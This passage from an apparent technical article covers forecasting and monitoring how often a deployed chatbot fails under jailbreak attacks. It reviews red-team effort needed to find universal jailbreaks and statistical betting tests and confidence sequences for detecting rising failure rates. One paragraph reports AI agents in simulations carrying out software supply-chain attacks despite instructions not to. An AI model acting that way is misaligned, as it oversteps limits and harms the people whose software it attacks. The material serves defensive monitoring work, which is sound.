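Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes such a forecast for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecast is that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. If new methods arrive at random at a rate of a per day and work for T days on average, at least one works for a share 1 − e^(−aT) of the time. If T is five days, the forecast corresponds to one new method every 22 to 47 days. If the example chatbot had a working method on 10% to 20% of days, and each such day brought 20 failures, the rate would be 20 to 40 per million, above the bound of 13 that allows for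 bursts.

### How quickly attackers find methods and developers block them

Most evidence on how quickly new attack methods appear comes from paid testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. For one model, this took an expert ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that the institute had needed six hours for GPT-5.5. In an earlier public challenge by Anthropic, only four of 339 testers got answers to all eight forbidden questions, after an average of 50 hours.

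| System | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–2025 | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another, released six months later | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| An early Anthropic classifier system | 50 hours on average for the four who succeeded | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | FAR.AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | FAR.AI |
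| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so over $14,200 | FAR.AI |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different definitions and testers, but they show that the rate at which attackers find new methods can vary enormously. Attackers who spent 100 skilled hours on a chatbot would find about 14 new methods if each took seven hours, and 600 if each took ten minutes. The real numbers would be lower if later methods were harder to find than the first.

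The UK institute attributes these differences mostly to how much companies invest in safeguards, and found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The differences can also be large within one model. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* said a jailbreak took about five hours for a closely guarded kind of biological request and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer therefore needs a separate arrival rate for each type of failure.

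Attackers may find many methods even after a long search has found none. Before the public challenge, 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak that gave detailed answers to most questions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finding one is about one per 1,000 hours. If equally skilled attackers spent 100,000 hours after release, they could find about 100 such jailbreaks, and that would still be consistent with the test result.

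Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 before release and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the US government had learned of a narrower jailbreak method found by Amazon researchers and had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. The method seems to have been minor, since Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. But thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak didn't mean that no jailbreaks would be reported in the first few days after release.

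Much less is known about how long attack methods keep working before they are blocked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks to months. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, so most of the delay must come from other steps, such as noticing the method or deploying the fix. Fable 5 returned with its new classifier after 19 days, but that isn't a measure of how long blocking a method takes, because the model was offline and the company was reviewing the case with the government. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute's test, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

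The number of attack methods reported also depends on how much developers pay for reports. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A higher reward would probably bring in more reports even if the model hadn't become easier to attack.

None of these tests measure the third input, how many people use a method once it is public. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates two things likely to affect that number, how easily an attacker can obtain the method and how much skill it takes to use. But a severity score doesn't give the number of failures per day, which still has to come from past attacks or from an assumption, such as the share of attackers in SCARCE.

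### Does the past help to predict new methods?

The case for using data on past attacks is that new methods often resemble old ones. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing into two halves by date and trained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the first half. The classifier reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. This couldn't have worked if the later attacks had nothing in common with the earlier ones. FAR.AI also found that some of its successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

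However, the later attacks in Anthropic's test were already in the data when the company trained the new classifier, so the attackers had no chance to respond to it. The result is good evidence that a developer can block variations of known methods, but much weaker evidence about what attackers will do once those are blocked.

The opposing argument is that only adversarial testing can reveal what attackers would find next. A result from AI agents acting on their own supports part of this argument. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which the UK institute switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity. GPT-5.5 never completed a software supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. A forecast based on GPT-5.5's record would have been zero. The institute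 concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, but called finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

A forecast needs current testing as well as the log and past incidents. Testing can show that an attack method exists, but not how many people would use it. The log and past incidents provide evidence about how attacks spread and how long they take to block. Testing is the better guide to how easily attackers can find a new method, especially after the safeguards have changed.

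*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could keep such a forecast up to date. The hypothetical developer pays a red team to keep attacking the system after release, using black markets, social media and newly published methods as real attackers would. The developer measures how much time the red team needs to get harmful requests answered and uses a model to convert this time into an estimate of risk. The developer has to act before the estimate exceeds a set limit.

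The forecast looks only one month ahead, on the assumption that the developer can correct a problem within that time. It also has to cover the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working during that month. This avoids predicting which attack method will appear, but it relies on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers and on the developer being able to respond within a month. If the example chatbot's developer took a month to respond to an attack causing 20 failures a day, that one method would cause 600 failures, twenty times as many as in the whole log.

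## How quickly can monitoring show that a bound no longer holds?

A developer who promises to respond to problems within a month must also notice them in that time. Changes in the model, its users or its attackers can push the failure rate above a stated limit, but the only sign in the log is extra failures, which can also occur by chance. Suppose the example chatbot's developer has told a regulator that the chatbot fails at most 3 times per million conversations, and the true rate then doubles to 6. The chatbot then averages 0.6 failures a day instead of 0.3, and more than half of days still have none.

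### Repeated looks

The developer could test the claim every day and raise an alarm if there are two or more failures. At 3 failures per million, this happens on 3.7% of days, so each day's test has a false alarm rate below 5%. But if the rate stays at 3 per million and failures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 98%. The 5% error rate applies to a single test on a day chosen in advance, so it doesn't apply when a developer tests every day and acts on the first alarm.

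Recomputing a bound from the whole log each day has the same flaw. Bounds on consecutive days share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

Checking the log every day until the bound is low enough also raises the chance of a false claim. Suppose the true rate is exactly 5 per million, and the developer will announce "below 5 per million" on the first day that the 95% upper bound falls below that rate. The developer can make the announcement on day 6 if the log has no failures, on day 10 if it has one, on day 13 if it has two, and on day 16 if it has three. The chance of making this false announcement is 5% on day 6 and almost 10% by day 16.

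Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that someone who checks a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms from five common drift detectors over 30 days of unchanged data. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, which compares how records spread over ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. The main cause was that small samples exceed the index's fixed cutoff by chance, not that the check was repeated.

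For three other detectors, Singh's tables give the same false-alarm counts with and without a stricter threshold at every sample size. The tables therefore don't support Singh's conclusion that the stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms for these detectors. Singh also concludes that it made them miss more real drift.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each moment, that all hold at once with a stated probability. A developer can therefore check it after every conversation and stop whenever the result seems decisive. At any given moment, its bound is wider than one designed for that moment alone.

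Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied this idea to deployed models. They wanted alarms only for harmful changes, since users can change a lot without the model doing any worse. Their method computes an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a confidence sequence of lower bounds on the average error rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance that the developer chose beforehand. If the upper bound and the sequence of lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The developer can also use a fixed limit instead of the pre-deployment error rate. The open-source library MAPIE includes a version of the method.

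The simplest formulas give bounds that are too loose for rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which Podkopaev and Ramdas give as an example for pre-deployment data, would add 430 per million to the estimate from 10 million conversations. They recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, which is very small when failures are rare.

An average over the whole deployment also changes slowly when the failure rate changes. If the example chatbot's failure rate had been 3 per million for 100 days and then doubled, the average would take another 100 days to reach 4.5 per million, even if the developer could measure the average without error.

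### Betting against the bound

A closely related method tests the current rate instead of the average. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most ε. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each conversation by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. λ can be anything from 0 up to 1/ε, so wealth never becomes negative. Failures increase it and harmless conversations reduce it slightly. The developer raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For δ = 5%, the alarm comes at 20.

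To see why this limits false alarms, let p be the chance that the next conversation fails, given everything that has happened so far. The average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − ε), so if p is at most ε for every conversation, average wealth never exceeds its starting value of 1. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and let q be the chance of ever getting there. The runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20q to average wealth, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

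The argument holds even if conversations aren't independent, and the bettor can change λ at any time as long as each bet uses only earlier results. It assumes that p never exceeds ε, which is stronger than assuming that the average rate is below ε.

### How long the alarm takes

For the example chatbot, ε is 3 per million. If the developer wants to detect a doubling to 6 per million and failures are independent, the best λ is almost exactly 1. Each failure then doubles the wealth, and 100,000 harmless conversations reduce it by 26%, or 0.3 in natural-log units. With 0.6 failures a day, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

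0.6 × ln 2 − 0.3 = 0.116 per day

The alarm requires log wealth to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 26 days. About 16 failures happen in that time, and about half of them would have happened without the increase. The table repeats the calculation for other increases, using the best λ for each. Real delays are somewhat longer, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

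| New failure rate per million | Days until the alarm | Failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 92 | 42 |
| 6 | 26 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 2 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more. Ten times the traffic would cut the delay from 26 days to 2.6, but the alarm would still take 16 failures. At the original traffic level, lowering the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% would raise the delay to 40 days and the number of failures to 24.

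The developer must choose λ without knowing the new rate, and a bad choice can delay or prevent detection. With λ = 1, a rise to 4.5 per million would take about 250 days to detect instead of 92. At 4 per million, wealth would shrink on average and an alarm might never come. Timans and colleagues therefore set λ from the mean and variance of recent results. Their shortcut formula suits common errors better than rare ones. In the example, it would give a λ of about 0.5 even with enough data to establish that the rate was 6 per million, and detection would take 32 days.

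A late change takes longer to detect, because the bettor loses wealth while the bound still holds. After 100 days at exactly 3 per million with λ = 1, wealth typically falls to about 1/10,000. If the rate then doubles, the bettor first has to recover this loss, and the alarm takes about 105 days instead of 26.

Farran's solution is to split the initial wealth among bets that start at different times. If one bet starts each day, the bet for day t gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). The shares add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. Splitting doesn't help with a doubling after 100 days, because the bet that starts on the right day has only about 1/10,000 of the wealth. But the delay added by these smaller shares grows slowly as the change comes later. For a doubling after 1,000 days, a single bet would need over 800 days to detect it, compared with about 145 for the divided one.

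Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that a developer could instead start a full new test at every moment and act on the first alarm. This reacts faster but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Instead, the developer controls the average time between false alarms.

### What bursts do to the alarm

Bursts violate the condition that the chance of failure never exceeds ε. Once an attack starts to spread, the next conversation's chance of failure is far above 3 in a million, even if the long-run rate is still 3 per million. With λ = 1, the 20 failures from the attack in the example log would multiply wealth by about a million in one day, which would set off an alarm if the attack came within about the first 46 days. After that, the bettor would typically have lost too much for 20 failures to bring wealth up to 20.

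If attacks like this arrive at random, on average once per 100 days, the chance of at least one in the first 46 days is 37%. A developer who expects a 5% chance of a false alarm would therefore see one much more often. The alarm correctly detects an attack on the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the long-run rate has risen.

To test the long-run rate, the developer can bet on days instead of conversations, with z equal to 1 if a day has any failure. In the example log, 11% of days have at least one. If that share doubled to 22%, the alarm would take about 60 days to go off, and if the failure rate had doubled too, about 36 failures would happen in that time. An attack that lasts several days would break the condition again, so the unit of time has to be longer than a typical attack.

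Changes in how often attacks spread take longest to detect. As with single failures, detecting a doubling takes about 16 events, but here each event is a whole attack. If the rate doubled from one to two attacks per 100 days, an alarm would take about 775 days to go off.

Running two monitors therefore makes sense. One tracks conversations to prompt a quick response to an attack, and the other tracks days or attacks to test whether the published bound still holds. If each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is at most 5%.

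### How the betting test performed

Timans and colleagues tested the method with ε and δ both at 10%. In one experiment, an image classifier had to recognise images unlike those it was trained on, and the share of such images rose in steps. They compared the betting test with a simple alarm that goes off when the recent average error exceeds 10%. They ran both on about 100 settings of the classifier's cutoff, 50 times each, using the last 50 images for each calculation.

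The simple alarm detected violations after 77 images on average, but its false alarm rate exceeded 10% in 71% of the settings. The betting test took 349 images and raised no false alarms. It also raised none on satellite images that changed over several years, or on data from an ageing ship's engine. These results suggest that the betting test is cautious in practice, since it could have raised some false alarms and still met its false alarm limit.

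An error rate of 10% is over 30,000 times the example chatbot's failure rate. The proof also covers rare failures, but the measured delays don't apply to them.

### A quiet monitor does not bound the future

A wealth below 20 means only that the failures so far are not enough evidence to reject the claim. If the rate rose to 6 per million yesterday, the monitor will almost certainly not raise an alarm today.

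The developer can reverse the bet to collect evidence that the rate is below a limit ε. The multiplier becomes 1 + λ(ε − z), so wealth grows with every harmless conversation. If ε is 5 per million, the true rate is 3 per million and failures are independent, wealth would reach 20 after about 64 days. Timans and colleagues point out that a conclusion that the rate is below ε remains valid indefinitely only if conditions never change. They offer no such assurance about future risk when conditions can change in any way.

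In *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, Mineiro and Howard (2023) bound the whole distribution of an outcome, averaged over all past conditions. For a chatbot, the outcome could be a severity score from 0 to 1, and the method would bound the share of conversations above each possible score. Under a principle they call "Always Valid And Sometimes Trivial", the bounds hold at all times and for any kind of dependence, but even for this past average they may be too wide to use however much data arrives.

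Mineiro and Howard's bounds start from a grid of scores and refine it as data arrive. If outcomes crowd into an ever narrower range, the grid may never become fine enough for the bounds to narrow. No method can avoid this in general, but Mineiro and Howard prove that their bounds narrow when outcomes stay reasonably spread out. A count of failures doesn't need a finer grid because it has only one cutoff. But even a perfect bound on the average over past conditions would not cover failures from an attack method that spreads later.

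### When the grader changes

The calculations so far assume that the monitor counts true failures. Detection takes much longer if the developer monitors the grader's flags instead. With the example grader, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, a doubling of the failure rate would raise the average from 10.24 flags a day to 10.48. The betting test would need almost three years to detect this increase. If a grader update raised the false-positive rate from 100 to 110 per million, the same test would raise an alarm after about 63 days, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

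*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes using anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The current grader scores an anchor at regular intervals. Since the anchors and their human labels never change, only a change in the grader can alter the average gap between its scores and the labels. A second betting test monitors this gap. If it raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon enough afterwards, the method attributes the drift to the grader.

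Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, using streams of 1,200 items. Li compared the betting test with the common practice of testing the recent gap against its old value at the 5% level whenever a new anchor score arrives. The common practice gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams for the answers and 67% for the summaries, compared with 3% for the betting test. Its rates were high because it repeated the test for each of the 240 anchor scores in a stream, and almost any of those tests could raise a false alarm.

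Li also tried two real changes to the grader. The first replaced one Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher scores. The anchors detected this change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. The main monitor tested only for falling scores, so the higher scores could not have caused a false alarm.

The second change was a stricter set of instructions, which made the system look worse by lowering most scores. With 200 anchors, one anchor score for every five items and a long allowance for late anchor alarms, the method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. The system had also become worse in half of these runs, but when both tests raise an alarm, the method reports only the grader because, according to Li, the main alarm can't be trusted once the grader has changed. A developer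 would therefore have to fix the grader and then check the system again.

The anchors have to react faster than the main monitor. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, Li's method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the system on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

For rare failures, a few hundred ordinary anchors aren't enough. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 100 to 110 per million would take about 6 million gradings of harmless conversations, even with the best bet. If the developer controls the grader, it is more efficient to run the old and new versions on the same traffic and have people read the conversations on which they disagree. This isn't possible when an outside company changes the grader without notice. Anchors chosen because they are hard to grade would probably reveal such a change sooner, but the developer couldn't use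 them to estimate how much it affects the measured failure rate.

### When every stream raises an alarm

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how often a test can raise an alarm when real data don't meet its assumptions. They monitored a program that continually corrects the forecasts of three prediction models, on five series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. They used a betting test to detect departures from exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. The test raised an alarm in all 135 runs, whereas a valid test at the 5% level would have raised a false alarm in at most about 7 on average if the data had been exchangeable.

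Han and Qu checked whether the test itself was faulty. On artificial exchangeable scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then gave the whole forecasting program artificial data with a fixed pattern and random noise, but no drift. The test raised an alarm in all 60 runs, usually within the first few dozen steps. So the program's scores were not exchangeable even without drift, but this check couldn't identify which part of the program was responsible. On the real series, one source of dependence was overlap between forecasts. Each covered 96 steps, so neighbouring forecasts had 95 target values in common.

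The alarms therefore correctly signalled that the data were not exchangeable, but they were useless as signs of a harmful change, because the order of such data carries information even when nothing has changed. Detectors designed for repeated changes also raised an alarm in all 135 runs.

The damage came from the program's automatic response to each alarm, which was to adapt faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During one disturbance in the weather series, frequent alarms kept this response active, and one model's peak forecast error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. For the other two models, the error grew so large that all six runs had to stop. Further tests showed that the partial reset caused these failures even without the other parts of the response.

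The test by Timans and colleagues doesn't assume exchangeability, so dependence alone wouldn't invalidate it. But bursts can violate the condition it does assume, and a chatbot developer also changes the system in response to alarms. Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data and testing the exact software in use on data that meet its assumptions. A chatbot developer could create such data by shuffling the conversations in an old log, which removes the bursts. If the monitor raises few or no alarms on the shuffled log but many on the original, the bursts are the likely reason.

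### Scarce and delayed labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference in each period, so people need to provide fewer labels. The method's limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the machine labels are. In the paper's tests, it detected harmful changes sooner than monitoring with human labels alone. For the example chatbot, however, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels a day would include a failure only about once a year, so reviewing flags and auditing the rest is a better use of reviewers' time.

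Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also works when labels arrive late or in batches, but the wait for labels delays the alarm. If reviewers took 14 days to label each conversation, the alarm for a doubled failure rate would come after 40 days instead of 26, and about 24 failures would have happened by then.

The problem is worse if only failures take 14 days to confirm. A developer who counts unconfirmed cases as harmless would leave out about four failures at the old rate, or eight at the new one. The last two weeks would always appear free of failures, and the bettor's wealth would fall when it should be growing. The simplest remedy is to update the wealth for each day only after reviewers have finished that day's cases.

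### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the alarm comes 26 days after the failure rate doubles, with 16 failures since the change and 30 in the 100 days before it. The developer now needs a new bound. Assuming failures are independent, pooling all 126 days gives an upper bound of 4.7 per million, which is below the true rate of 6. Using only the last 26 days gives an upper bound of 9.3 per million.

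The developer doesn't know exactly when the change happened. After an alarm, Farran's method estimates the date by comparing every possible starting date and choosing the one after which the data differ most from the earlier data. When the method is applied to a failure rate, this date tends to fall just before a run of failures, so the estimated new rate is likely to be too high. An overestimate is usually acceptable for an upper bound. If the records show an event that explains the change, such as a new model version, it is better to restart the log from the date of that event than from the estimated date.

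The developer could also use only data logged after the alarm. This avoids any bias from choosing the date, but even if the first day had no failures, the bound could be no lower than 30 per million. Until enough new data arrive, the bound from the last 26 days is more useful to publish.

Reporting a wider bound informs people about the risk but doesn't reduce it. If 9.3 per million is more than the regulator accepts, the developer has to restrict use, for example by switching off role-play or sending risky requests to a stricter filter. Han and Qu's results are a good reason to start with measures that are easy to reverse and do little harm if the alarm is false. Retraining the model meets neither condition, and afterwards most of the existing log evidence would be about an old system.

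The developer also needs to restart the monitor after each alarm. Resetting wealth to 1 each time adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. Allowing a 2.5% chance for the first run, 1.25% for the second and so on keeps the total below 5%, but each halving delays detection of a doubled failure rate by about 6 days.
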